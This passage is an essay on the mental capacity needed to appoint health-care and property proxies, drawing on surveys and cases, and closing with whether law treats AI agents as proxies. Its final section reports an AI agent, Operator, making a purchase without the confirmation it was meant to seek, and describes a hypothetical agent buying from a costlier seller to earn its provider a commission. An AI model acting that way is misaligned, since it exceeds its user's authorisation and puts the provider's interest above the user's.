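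People can have sensible, practical reasons for choosing a proxy that have little to do with who would be best at weighing treatments. In interviews for *I decide myself*, one patient had chosen a close friend because her relationship with her son had been difficult since her divorce. Another had chosen the niece she lived with because her brothers were busy with work and their own families.

The objection is that a healthy woman's trust may be better founded than Ms. A's, even if she gives the same reason. She has probably noticed over the years how her daughter behaves, and she could appoint somebody else if her daughter's behavior changed. The Swiss respondents who completely trusted their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely to have discussed their end-of-life wishes with someone, usually a spouse or child. Some of them were therefore trusting people who had had a chance to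 learn what they wanted.

People also choose proxies for reasons other than affection. Many respondents in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* wanted relatives to decide because they believed their relatives knew which treatments they would want. Earlier research suggests that relatives often do not know. This supports the parity argument, if awkwardly. If doctors let healthy people appoint a proxy because of a mistaken belief, they can hardly disqualify Ms. A because she cannot predict what her daughter would choose.

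But parity alone is not a reason to prefer a low standard, since a state could also treat everyone equally by examining everyone strictly. Strict examination might still be a bad idea because of what happens to the people who fail.

### Who decides if the appointment fails

When a patient fails the test for a treatment decision, someone who can presumably decide better makes it for her. If she fails the test for appointing a proxy, the decision passes to someone she did not choose, so rejecting her choice of proxy protects her only if that person would decide better than the one she wanted.

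A legal ranking of default surrogates cannot account for how particular relatives behave, so it may select someone unsuitable. Relias Media's *Even caring surrogates can make inappropriate choices* describes a patient whose estranged wife had legal authority over his care, although he had not seen her in years. When she heard that he was suffering, she replied, "Good, I want him to suffer." If he could still name a friend as his proxy, a test of capacity strict enough to disqualify him from doing so would have left his wife in charge.

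In *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, 33.9% of respondents who had not appointed a proxy wanted their doctors, rather than their relatives, to decide.

Many patients, however, would choose the same person the law would. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* summarizes a 2008 study of people with mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease, nearly all of whom chose as their proxy the spouse or adult child who was already their partner in a drug study. Failing the test would have made less difference to them, but it could still have made some. Appel notes in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* that New York gives proxies wider powers over end-of-life decisions than it gives default surrogates, so appointing the person who would have decided anyway might avoid a court hearing and a delay in treatment.

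The argument matters most, then, for patients who want someone the law would pass over. Appel would also examine these patients more closely. He recommends the least scrutiny when the chosen proxy is already the default surrogate, and more when the patient's choice displaces someone. But he would not make the examination too burdensome for a patient who has never appointed anyone, because she probably never considered the matter and did not deliberately rely on the default rules.

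The two views are compatible if doctors check more carefully without requiring the patient to understand more. If Ms. A had a husband but chose her daughter as her proxy, her doctor might come back the next day to see whether she still wanted her daughter in that role. The doctor would not need to ask her about the operation.

This argument gives a good reason to stop a wife from deciding for her husband if she wants him to suffer, but it is not evidence that he is able to choose a proxy. Almost anyone he might name would be a better decision-maker than she is, even if he picked the name at random.

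### What the proxy adds

Ms. A needs a proxy because she cannot weigh the risks of the operation, so it would be odd to require her to weigh them before she could appoint one. If her daughter supplies the missing ability, Ms. A needs only enough ability to choose her daughter.

People with more ability than Ms. A also rely on others in this way. Largent et al. describe many ways of deciding with others, between total independence and total dependence, and observe that a patient's capacity does not necessarily determine which she uses. In interviews for *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, one man said he trusted his wife's judgment more than his own written wishes, because he might have been a completely different person when he wrote them. A woman was happy to leave decisions to her children because her daughter was a doctor and would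 "find the right way".

Most proxies are not doctors, and some may be unable to do the job. *Competency to Decide for Another* (2020) describes a situation it presents as fairly standard, in which a husband and wife appoint each other, one develops severe dementia, and the other is also impaired. A husband who can no longer follow a doctor's explanation may not notice that his wife can't follow it either. The article suggests evaluating the spouse who has to decide. This seems right, but it means somebody still has to test for medical understanding, in the proxy if not in the patient.

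A proxy who understands the medicine may not know what the patient would want. How much that matters depends partly on whether patients expect their proxies to follow their wishes exactly.

### How much leeway older people would give

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, surveyed 503 people aged 50 and over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The respondents imagined that they could no longer make decisions and said whether they would want to join each of four dementia studies. They then said how much leeway they would give a close family member to make the opposite choice for them.

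| Study | Would want to take part | Would give some leeway | Would give complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture | 84% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
| New drug | 92% | 55.1% | 15.5% |
| Vaccine | 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| Gene transfer (brain surgery) | 48% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

Most people would let a relative overrule them to some extent, but few would give the relative complete freedom to do so. The researchers did not define "some leeway", so respondents may have meant different things by it. In *Surrogate consent for dementia research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009) had found similar proportions, from 54.8% to 66.8%, in a national survey of 1,515 Americans aged 51 and over.

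These totals combine permission to keep people out of a study they want to join with permission to enroll them in one they don't. Nearly everyone wanted to join the drug study, so almost all the leeway they gave was permission to keep them out. Among people who did not want to join a study, only 36–43% would let a relative enroll them anyway, and for gene transfer they made up 18.5% of all respondents. People seem more willing to let a relative be cautious on their behalf than to let one expose them to a risk they have refused. It is hard to say what this implies for Ms. A, because refusing a hip operation is not clearly the cautious choice.

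The respondents who gave leeway mainly explained that their relatives would have newer or better information when the time came. This supports the idea that a proxy supplies something the principal lacks. Those who gave none tended to see the decision as their own by right, whatever their relatives might learn later. An 81-year-old man in *Experiences of Older Adults with Frailty Not Completing an Advance Directive* left decisions to his family for a different reason, which was at least partly concern for their feelings. He thought his children would be heartbroken to see him kept on life-sustaining treatment, so they should decide what was best.

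To test whether people give leeway because they have not thought much about it, the Michigan researchers randomly assigned some respondents to a day of expert talks and discussion with other participants. This group became slightly more willing to give leeway than the control group in three of the four studies, although one increase had faded after a month and another appeared only then. At that point, 71% of the group would give leeway even for gene transfer.

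However, only 29% of the eligible people contacted agreed to take part, and the survey was about research, not treatment. Respondents also answered about "a close family member", so they could imagine a relative they already trusted. They might not give the same leeway to someone whose motives they could not judge.

### When trust may be misplaced

Each argument for the lower standard also depends to some extent on the premise that the patient's trust is evidence about the person she trusts. Ms. A's trust probably is, because she has known her daughter for decades and formed her opinion of her long before the fall. Other patients' trust could be much weaker evidence.

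Suppose a man with dementia has named the same nephew every time he has been asked over the past year, and knows that the nephew would make his medical decisions. The nephew visits every week and is steadily emptying the man's bank account. The man would pass Navin's test and would have done well on Utah's former factors, which favored a consistent choice and a long relationship. But his consistency is not reassuring, because someone who is good at exploiting people will also be good at keeping their trust.

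Healthy people also appoint relatives who steal from them, so parity seems to favor letting the appointment stand. But a healthy uncle could look at his bank statements and change his mind, so the doctor might explain to this man what his nephew has been doing. If he replies that he knows about the money, but that his nephew is the only person who sits with him when he is frightened, he has a reason that others can understand. If he cannot take in the information at all, he would probably trust his nephew whatever the nephew did, so his trust is very little evidence that the nephew deserves it.

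Rejecting the appointment might not help the uncle. If the nephew is his only relative, the default rules could give the nephew authority anyway. A careful daughter, if he had one, would be a much better alternative. The nephew may also understand the medical facts well, but he lacks concern for his uncle, which the argument about supplied ability assumes a proxy has.

Some courts have looked at this more directly. Legal Consolidated's *Were you of sound mind when you signed your Power of Attorney?* discusses a 2010 Australian case, *Szozda v Szozda*, in which the judge considered whether the principal understood "who" she was appointing as well as "what" powers she was giving. The "who" includes the person's trustworthiness. A test like this is more likely to identify the uncle's problem than one that requires only a consistent choice and an understanding of the role.

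A different problem arises if a woman wants to appoint a hospital visitor she met this morning. She gives the same name all afternoon and understands that the visitor would decide for her, so she may meet the two requirements that Navin and colleagues set. But the relationship they describe is almost entirely missing, and her trust in the visitor is untested. Her trust therefore gives the doctor little reason to expect the visitor to be an excellent proxy, though the visitor might turn out to be one.

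Most people do not choose a near-stranger, so the evidence about spouses and children does not support her choice. Still, a healthy adult could appoint one, and might have a good reason. If her children were fighting over her money, she might want someone with no stake in the outcome. The doctor should therefore ask the woman why she wants the visitor. It also matters who else is available. If she has no family or friends, the alternative might be a guardian who is also a stranger to her, though one whose powers a judge has limited.

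A delusion can create trust that has nothing to do with how the trusted person behaves. If a woman names her neighbor because she thinks he is her dead brother, she has not correctly identified him and would fail even the undemanding test in the 2023 Act. The case is harder if she recognizes her neighbor but chooses him because she falsely believes that her husband is poisoning her and that everyone but the neighbor is involved, because she still has a consistent preference, understands what a proxy does and can explain her choice.

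The law of wills offers a possible approach. Codea's *What is mental capacity as it applies to the preparation of wills* explains that a person making a will must be free from delusions that would affect how she leaves her property. For a proxy, the question would be whether she would make the same choice without the delusion. The woman might, if her marriage has been unhappy for years and her neighbor has long looked after her. The man with the forcefield delusion could still appoint his sister, because the delusion does not explain why he trusts her.

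If the delusion explains the woman's choice, her trust is poor evidence of either man's suitability as a proxy. Choosing her husband could still have drawbacks, since she may be terrified when she learns that he is deciding, and refuse treatment because he agreed to it. Someone else whom she trusts for reasons unconnected with the delusion might be better than either of them.

The research on relatives' predictions suggests that healthy people also have false beliefs about their proxies. Talking with the proxy could correct many of those beliefs, but the woman might interpret anything her husband said as part of the plot.

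### Conditions for the lower standard

Not every argument needs all of the following conditions, but the case for the lower standard becomes weaker as more of them fail.

- The patient can identify the proxy and understands that this person will make decisions for her.
- She has known the proxy long enough for the proxy to have let her down, and was able to notice if that happened. She may have formed her opinion before she became ill, provided that the proxy has not changed since.
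- She can take in new evidence about the proxy, or someone else is in a position to notice a problem.
- Neither a delusion nor pressure from another person explains her choice.
- The proxy can understand the medical decisions and cares enough about her to make them for her benefit.
- The proxy knows roughly what she would want, or she is content to let the proxy decide differently.
- The person who would decide if the appointment failed is not clearly better.
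- She is choosing a person and not giving instructions about treatment.

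## When the standard rises: wide powers, replaced proxies and weak safeguards

The law can require less capacity to appoint a proxy if a court or a relative is likely to catch a bad proxy. The English judge Hoffmann J used this reasoning in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), a case about property, not health care.

Miss K had signed an enduring power of attorney, and some of her relatives objected to its registration. According to the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Lambourne v Marrable* (2023), a later case quoting Hoffmann at length, the Master of the Court of Protection found that Miss K had understood what an enduring power was and who would hold it. But a mental disorder left her unable to manage her own property, and the Master refused registration.

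Hoffmann allowed the appeal. Miss K still owned her property, and he saw "no logical reason" why she could not give someone else powers she was unable to exercise herself. She had to understand the power of attorney but did not have to be capable of everything it authorized. He also expected many people to sign such powers after their symptoms had begun, and could think of no policy reason to stop a person from choosing her own proxy instead of relying on the court.

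He accepted a list of four things that the principal should understand:

- The proxy will be able to take complete authority over her affairs.
- The proxy will in general be able to do anything with her property that she could have done.
- The proxy's authority will continue if she becomes mentally incapable.
- If she becomes mentally incapable, she will not be able to revoke the power unless the court confirms the revocation.

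The first two apply only if the document gives powers that wide. Hoffmann thought a principal had to understand more than that "Cousin William" could look after the property, but he did not expect anyone to pass an examination on the statute.

Everything on the list is about the power itself. A woman could understand all four points even if she had forgotten how many houses she owned or had badly misjudged Cousin William. But the list is more demanding than the 2023 Act's test for appointing a health-care proxy, which requires her to recognize the proxy and know how they are related.

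The last item may explain part of the difference. Miss K could not easily take back her power once she became incapable, whereas the 2023 Act makes it about as easy for Ms. A to dismiss her daughter as to appoint her. In *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*, Appel similarly finds the case for a low standard especially compelling if the patient can revoke the document at any time and her disagreement with the proxy ends the proxy's authority.

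Hoffmann argued against setting the standard too high because a power of attorney, unlike a gift or a will, does not give the property away, and because the proxy's use of the power was "hedged about on all sides with statutory protection". It seems to follow that the standard should rise where the protection is weaker, though he did not say so.

A more recent English case shows that the standard is low but that some people still fail it. *When power of attorney is invalid* describes a man with a learning disability and schizophrenia who in 2009 gave two relatives a lasting power of attorney, the type that replaced enduring powers in England and Wales in October 2007 (The National Archives, *J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)*). After signing, he told his family that it was a very important paper and that the two relatives would be looking after his money. In 2022 the court held that the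 power had never been valid, because he had not understood its scope, when his relatives could use it or what would happen if he did not sign.

Nobody suggested that his family had put improper pressure on him, and he did not want the power revoked. He knew and trusted the people he had appointed. That might well have been enough under the 2023 Act if he had been choosing someone to make medical decisions, but, like knowing about Cousin William, it was not enough for a power that gave them control of all his money.

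### A £3.2 million award

The High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland's *In the Matter of JG* (2026) involved a much larger sum. JG is a 30-year-old man with cerebral palsy and a learning disability caused by medical negligence. In 2009 he received damages of £3,242,690, which the court invested for him. Court-appointed controllers had managed his affairs since he turned 18. The first were his parents, and by 2024 they were his mother and a solicitor, Michael Graham.

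JG makes garden furniture for a living and wanted money for his workshop. He felt that people did not listen to him about this. His controllers had to keep applying to the court for funds, and the delays had put his swimming pool out of use for two years. In October 2024 he signed an enduring power of attorney appointing his mother and a trust company owned by Graham's firm. (The 2023 Act allows only individuals to be health-care proxies, but in Northern Ireland a company can hold a power over property.)

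Master Wells refused to register the power. She thought that its purpose was to move the compensation out of court with "effectively no protective oversight", and that the legislation did not provide for using an enduring power this way. She feared unnecessary risk and a lack of control over fees. Graham was both JG's solicitor and a director of the trust company, which she saw as a potential conflict of interest. She was also content with how the court had invested the money, and the medical evidence had not persuaded her that JG understood everything he needed to.

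That last doubt had some basis. Dr English, who examined JG in April 2024, found that he could not yet make an enduring power, though he was learning to manage money and might become able to. Six months later she found that he could, but did not mention her earlier report. For the appeal, the Official Solicitor, a public official who had become JG's temporary controller, obtained a report from another expert, Dr Hann, who examined JG on the same four points from *Re K* and also found him capable. Hann's report is from February 2026, so it is better evidence of JG's ability then than on the day he signed, but it makes English's second opinion more believable than her first.

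The Official Solicitor first agreed that the court should register the power if JG had capacity and nothing else was wrong with it. Shortly before the appeal hearing, those acting for the Official Solicitor argued that registration also had to be in JG's best interests. The judge, Humphreys J, called this "perplexing" and found no authority for it. Under a best-interests test, a court could accept that JG was able to choose his proxies and still refuse them because it preferred its own management of his affairs. Humphreys wrote that courts should be paternalistic only when the person lacks the capacity in question.

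He allowed the appeal in April 2026, ended the controllership, registered the power, and ordered the transfer of the investments out of court. He also thought JG would have passed a best-interests test, since JG would get his money faster and pay less tax.

The size of the award added nothing to what JG had to understand. But Humphreys still considered the safeguards relevant. He replied to the Master that JG's mother and the company would owe JG legal duties, and that the court could still demand accounts, give directions and order the repayment of excessive fees. He also thought a trusted relative and a professional company made a sensible combination.

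The Master was right that JG would lose some protection. Under the old arrangement, somebody had to ask the court before spending much of the money, whereas the new one relies on somebody noticing a problem and bringing it to the court. It is hard to know whether Humphreys would have been as relaxed if JG had appointed only a friend he had met a month earlier. On capacity alone, the decision should have been the same, but relatives can object that a proxy is unsuitable, and the court had some discretion because JG already had controllers.

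### Whether wider powers take more understanding

In *Lambourne v Marrable*, a rich man's relatives argued that complicated affairs should raise the standard. Harvey Marrable had built up a large bakery business on Australia's Gold Coast, and in 2020, at 88, he appointed family members under enduring powers. In June 2022, hospital doctors found that he had lost capacity. His family took control of his bank accounts and wanted him to go into a nursing home. He revoked their powers at the end of June and appointed other people in August.

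His relatives asked the court to declare the revocations and new appointments invalid. They pointed out that he could no longer explain how he had restructured his companies the year before. They argued that a principal has to know enough about his assets to see what kinds of decisions the proxy might make, and that the more complicated the assets, the more he has to understand. They relied on earlier cases from other Australian states.

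In *Ranclaud v Cabban* (1988), Young J said that to give a general power of attorney, a 79-year-old woman in a rest home would have to understand not only that someone would look after her affairs, but also "what sort of things the Attorney could do ...". He said this in passing, since he did not have to decide whether her power was valid. Applied to AI agents, this test would require a user to know what the software can buy without further approval.

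*Ghosn v Principle Focus* (2008) shows what this could mean for a complicated estate. Mr. Moussi was the sole director of two companies that held properties on trust. The judge thought Mr. Moussi had to know that his proxy could transfer control of the companies, even to himself, and sell the properties at whatever price the proxy chose. Mr. Moussi did not have to understand every detail of the planned transactions.

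In *Szozda v Szozda* (2010), Barrett J wrote that a proxy with a general power could pay the principal's bills, but could also sell her stamp collection, have her dog put down or move her to a nursing home, without asking her first or telling her afterwards. The principal therefore had to consider whether she wanted anyone to have that much control, and whether this particular person was trustworthy and wise enough to have it. But Barrett J rejected a comparison with making a will, because a person giving a general power has no particular transaction in mind to understand.

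In *Scott v Scott* (2012), Lindsay J doubted that one rule could cover every power of attorney. He would consider the parties and their relationship, the terms of the document, the business the proxy might do, and how much it could affect the principal. He also warned against turning helpful passages from other cases into general rules.

These cases require more understanding as the power widens, but mainly of the power itself. *Ghosn* comes closest to requiring knowledge of the assets, and even there Mr. Moussi needed only to know what his proxy could do with them. A very wide power may be fairly easy to understand. "He can do anything you could do" is simpler than a list of ten permitted transactions with a limit on each, although it is difficult to realize how much it covers.

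The Queensland judge, Martin SJA, rejected the relatives' proportional test partly because it would shift the burden of proof. Queensland presumes that a principal has capacity, but such a vague requirement would in practice make the principal prove that he understood enough. English law also puts the burden on the objector, and the Court of Appeal added in *In Re W (Enduring Power of Attorney)* (2001) that hostility between the proxy and other relatives is no reason to invalidate a power.

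Martin's more important reason was that the earlier cases came from places where proxies had fewer statutory duties. A Queensland proxy must ask for the principal's views and help him take part in decisions as far as practicable, so Martin did not think Barrett's description applied there. Hoffmann's reasoning is similar, in that better protection justifies requiring less of the principal. New South Wales differs from Queensland in degree, however. LexBlog's *Powers of Attorney Act 2003 implications from Singer v No Defendant* (2026) quotes a provision that lets some New South Wales proxies ask a tribunal for advice and lets the tribunal approve or disapprove an act in advance.

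Queensland's own test is not trivial either, since the statute lists six things a principal must understand. These include that he can limit the proxy's power and that he will be unable to oversee its use effectively once he can no longer revoke the power. Martin found that Harvey had lost capacity in early June but had regained it by 27 June, when he began revoking the powers. The revocations were therefore valid, and he also had capacity to make the August appointments.

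One of the new proxies, Jason McGifford, had worked in the bakery as a boy and had become close to Harvey again only in the previous few years. The relatives suspected he was after the money. Martin replied that if McGifford had wanted the money, he would not have agreed to become a proxy, because many rules stop proxies from profiting. That seems too confident, because although the rules would discourage an honest person who was tempted, a dishonest one might expect to break them unnoticed.

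### Money and personal care in Ontario

Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* does require some knowledge of the assets. Under section 8, a person giving a continuing power of attorney for property, which is Ontario's name for an enduring one, must:

- know what kinds of property she has and roughly what they are worth
- be aware of what she owes her dependants
- know that the proxy will be able to do anything with her property that she could do, except make a will, subject to any limits in the document
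- know that the proxy must account for what he does
- know that she can revoke the power while she is capable
- appreciate that her property may lose value if the proxy manages it badly
- appreciate that the proxy could misuse his authority.

She can give the power even if she is incapable of managing the property herself, so the test is still separate from the one for making her own decisions. But it is far stricter than section 47, the test for personal care.

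The two tests also treat trust differently. Section 47 requires the ability to recognize a proxy's good intentions, while section 8 requires the person appointing the proxy to appreciate that he might abuse his position. A woman who said that her son would never take a penny from her might do well on the first test and badly on the second, because she could be right about him and still fail to understand the risk.

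The stakes cannot easily explain why more understanding is required for money than for decisions that could end a person's life. A better explanation may be that a property proxy can take the money for himself and often acts with nobody watching, whereas a health-care proxy usually gains nothing from choosing one treatment over another, and a doctor has to carry out the decision. This explanation fits less well when the health-care proxy stands to inherit. It also fits other personal care less well, since a proxy can neglect someone's food or hygiene at home for a long time before a professional sees it.

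### When the patient has already chosen someone else

An appointment can call for more care for reasons other than the proxy's powers. Appel advises examiners to look harder at a choice that displaces a default surrogate. This advice is part of a four-category scheme that also covers patients who replace an earlier proxy. With each successive category, the examiner should be more certain of the patient's capacity. The examples here are not Appel's.

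| Appointment | Example | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy would have decided anyway | Ms. A names her daughter, who is her closest relative | Least |
| The proxy displaces the default surrogate, and there was no earlier proxy | Ms. A names a friend ahead of her daughter | More, but not a heavy burden |
| The proxy replaces an earlier one, and an event explains the change | Ms. A named her husband, has since divorced him, and now names her daughter | Substantially more, but less if the event is a convincing explanation |
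| The proxy replaces an earlier one, and no event explains the change | Ms. A named her daughter last year and now names a friend | Most |

The standard rises most between the second row and the third. A patient who named her daughter last year has already considered who should decide for her and chose someone other than the friend. If her illness produced the new choice, accepting it would go against what she really wanted. But if the earlier proxy has died, Appel would treat the patient much like someone appointing a proxy for the first time.

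The categories do not change what the patient has to understand. An examiner could use the criteria of Moye and colleagues or of Navin and colleagues in all four rows, and would just apply them more carefully in the last. Wicclair takes a similar view of high-stakes treatment decisions.

Appel's approach is sensible, but the last two rows can be hard to tell apart, because people fall out with their relatives in private and a confused patient may be unable to describe a real quarrel. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of a patient who cannot follow a complex medical decision but knows she no longer wants her sister as proxy, because they have fallen out. If she could not remember why they fell out, an examiner might put her in the last row when she belongs in the third.

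Harvey Marrable's case shows the opposite difficulty, which is that an event that explains a change of proxy can also give someone else an opportunity to encourage it. Harvey had an obvious reason to replace his family, and even an expert witness called by the relatives' side could see why he was aggrieved. But Martin also found that McGifford had made Harvey's mistrust of his family worse.

### The safeguards around a human proxy

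The protection Hoffmann had in mind comes from several rules. The 2023 Act contains most of them for health care, and other laws add some that it lacks.

| Safeguard | 2023 Act | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the proxy | Loyalty, reasonable care, and following the patient's known wishes (section 17) | Ontario's property proxies must keep accounts once the principal is incapable |
| Disqualified persons | Anyone a court finds dangerous to the patient, and people who own or work for her nursing home, unless they are family (section 8(b)) | Ontario bars people paid to provide her with care or support from being personal-care proxies, unless they are family |
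| Witnesses | One adult, who cannot be the proxy or the proxy's partner (section 8(d)) | Ontario requires two |
| Registration | None | In Northern Ireland, the proxy must apply to the court when the principal is becoming incapable, and notify relatives |
| Court supervision | A court can review a finding that the patient lacks capacity (section 6) | Northern Ireland's court can demand records and give the proxy directions |
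| Objection | If the patient disputes a finding of incapacity, the proxy's power generally stops until a second professional or a court confirms it (sections 5 and 18) | Relatives in Northern Ireland can object to registration because of fraud, pressure or an unsuitable proxy |
| Revocation | Any act that clearly shows she wants to end the appointment, if she has capacity to revoke it (section 15) | In Northern Ireland, a principal who has become incapable needs the court's confirmation |

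Some of these rules protect patients even if nobody suspects anything. A nursing home employee cannot become a resident's proxy unless he is family. The Uniform Law Commission says this is because residents depend so heavily on the home, not because its staff are inherently suspect. Under section 21, a health professional must also tell the patient, if possible, what her proxy has decided before carrying it out. Ms. A would then have a chance to protest before the surgeons operated.

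Most of the other safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem. The man whose lasting power of attorney the English court held invalid had signed the correct form, a legal executive had certified that he understood it, and a public office had registered it. The certificate did not mention his learning disability, and nobody raised concerns until his care home's manager did in 2019, about ten years later. Landmark Chambers' *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* concludes that people who give these certificates need to record how they adapted their assessment to the person's impairment.

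The 2023 Act also protects proxies from liability for a decision, even an unreasonable one, if they tried in good faith to follow the patient's wishes. That probably makes people more willing to serve, but it means the duties in section 17 protect patients less from a proxy's poor judgment than from dishonesty.

If safeguards justify a low standard, a principal who gives them up should have to understand more. Ontario and the 2023 Act both apply this principle. In Ontario, a power of attorney for personal care can allow the proxy to use force to take the principal to a place of treatment and keep her there. It can also waive her right to have a tribunal review certain findings that she is incapable. Either provision takes effect only if a qualified assessor finds, within 30 days after she signs, that she is capable of personal care and understands what the provision does. This is a higher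 standard than the one in section 47.

The same requirement applies if she waives only her right to a review, which is evidence that losing a safeguard can itself raise the standard. The requirement for force is weaker evidence, since it could exist simply because force is a serious matter.

The 2023 Act lets states adopt a similar rule for mental health care. A person can direct that she may not revoke her directive during a particular kind of crisis, for example if she expects to refuse a medication that has helped her before. A directive ordinarily needs one witness, who may attend by video, but this direction requires two witnesses in the room with her. They must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, she understood the direction's risks and benefits, which she would not have to understand just to appoint a proxy.

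## Whether the law treats an AI agent as a proxy

The safeguards around a human proxy work because a proxy can owe duties and be held to them in court. American and English law do not currently treat software as able to do either. A user who authorizes an AI agent instead has a contract with the provider, and separate rules generally treat the software's actions as the user's own.

### Two persons who agree

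The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons. The principal shows that she wants the other person, the legal agent, to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and he agrees. "Fiduciary" means that he must put her interests ahead of his own in what he does for her. Legal agents include employees, brokers and, with some special rules, proxies under a power of attorney.

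Whether someone counts as a legal agent can depend on the principal's right to control them. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a lawsuit over a website message that accused a woman of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. A commercial sponsor had given the website's operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published, so the judges agreed that he was not the sponsor's legal agent.

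A legal agent must also use judgment, because no principal can spell everything out. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss tells them at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier instead of $75 for the postal service. Because the boss set no price limit and stressed the urgency, the assistant probably has authority to choose the courier.

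An AI agent could make the same choice for much the same reasons, but it cannot agree to a legal relationship and has no money to compensate a user it harms. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's official comment: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

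The comparison to a typewriter no longer fits well, because an AI agent may have to make choices, such as which courier to use. Kolt observes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology advances. He adds that the comment cites only one supporting article and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. But even software with better judgment could not own property or pay damages unless the law made it a legal person.

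English law takes the same position, according to *AI and agency law* (2025), by the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore. The firm sees no serious move toward legal personality for AI in the UK. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not propose changing the law.

The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 Act is even clearer about medical decisions. It defines a health-care agent as an "individual" and an individual as an adult or emancipated minor. The Act also has a broader term, "person", which includes businesses, but does not use it for this role. Ms. A therefore could not appoint an AI agent or its provider as her proxy.

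The rules can differ for property, as JG's trust company shows. In some places a provider could perhaps hold a power over a user's money, but it would then owe the user a proxy's duties, which providers do not usually accept.

### The contract with the provider

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four providers accepted the duties of a legal agent or fiduciary. They warned users about accuracy, disclaimed warranties, made users responsible for how they used the output, and limited their own liability. Paying for a premium version generally gave users more access but placed no additional duties on the provider.

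Not all of the terms expressly denied that the provider was the user's legal agent. OpenAI's agreement for business customers did, but its consumer terms did not. Without an express denial, a user could argue that some other body of law makes the provider her legal agent, though she would have to overcome terms that place most of the risk on her.

Greenwood points out that companies selling software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal privilege that protects their communications. Providers of consumer AI agents could offer similar commitments if they thought enough customers would pay for them.

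### Whose purchase is it?

A user's contract with the provider of an AI agent does not settle whether the user has to pay for what the agent buys. Desai and Riedl recount that OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent, bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and taxes. Operator was supposed to ask before taking a significant or irreversible step, but the journalist said it did not. He learned of the purchase from a credit card notification.

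If a human assistant had gone beyond his authority in this way, the journalist might not have had to pay. DeMott explains that a principal is also bound by "apparent authority", which exists when something the principal did gives a seller good reason to believe the legal agent has permission. In one case, a man used a company's email address to buy railcars, and his check for about $115,000 bounced. The court refused to make the company pay, because giving someone an email address does not show that he may buy railcars.

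With software, the user cannot rely on the same defense. DeMott writes that under agency law, a program's malfunction has the same consequences for its user as any other tool's, even if nobody expected it. The journalist might be able to complain to OpenAI or dispute the card payment, but he could not tell the shop that an unauthorized person had placed the order.

US legislation takes a similar approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review. DeMott notes that, despite the name, the Act's official commentary describes the program as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. A federal statute on electronic signatures treats such programs the same way.

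Under the model law, individuals may cancel a transaction if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, even their own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Greenwood treats this as a right that a provider's terms cannot take away. However, the rule fits someone who mistypes an order on a shop's automated website better than someone whose own AI agent buys the wrong thing. It may not help a confused user at all if the order is exactly what she asked for but she did not understand that she was buying it.

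UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, published a model law on automated contracting that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action to the person who uses the system to take such actions, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. The user cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

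Under an optional article 8, the other party cannot rely on an AI agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A shop that receives an order for a dozen expensive eggs has no reason to suspect anything, but a pizzeria that receives an order for a thousand pizzas probably ought to call the customer. Desai and Riedl take the pizza example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

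European work is at an earlier stage. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced a proposed legal framework, adopted in April 2025, for consumers who use AI to make contracts. The Institute is now drafting accompanying standard contract terms in a project that runs until March 2027. Slides by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the reporters on the rules, list principles for automated decisions, including the allocation of risks to the "operator". For a shopping agent, the operator could be the provider. That would be much better for consumers than a rule that makes users responsible for every unexpected purchase.

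### Whether agency law should apply anyway

Desai and Riedl think agency law is useful only by analogy. They would treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, because the threat of a lawsuit does not deter software as it does a human agent. They also worry that a company could use its software's independence to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

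In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One seller has a model for $300, but the AI agent buys an identical one from another seller for $350 because the agent's provider earns a commission on the sale. The software has followed the user's instruction, but a human legal agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to avoid such conflicts. They also propose that an AI agent explain any irreversible step before taking it.

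This would probably prevent many bad purchases, but it would not give the user a right to her $50 if the training failed or the provider changed it. The explanation also protects only a user who can follow it. Someone with dementia may not understand a clear message about a purchase, just as she may not understand a clear explanation of hip surgery.

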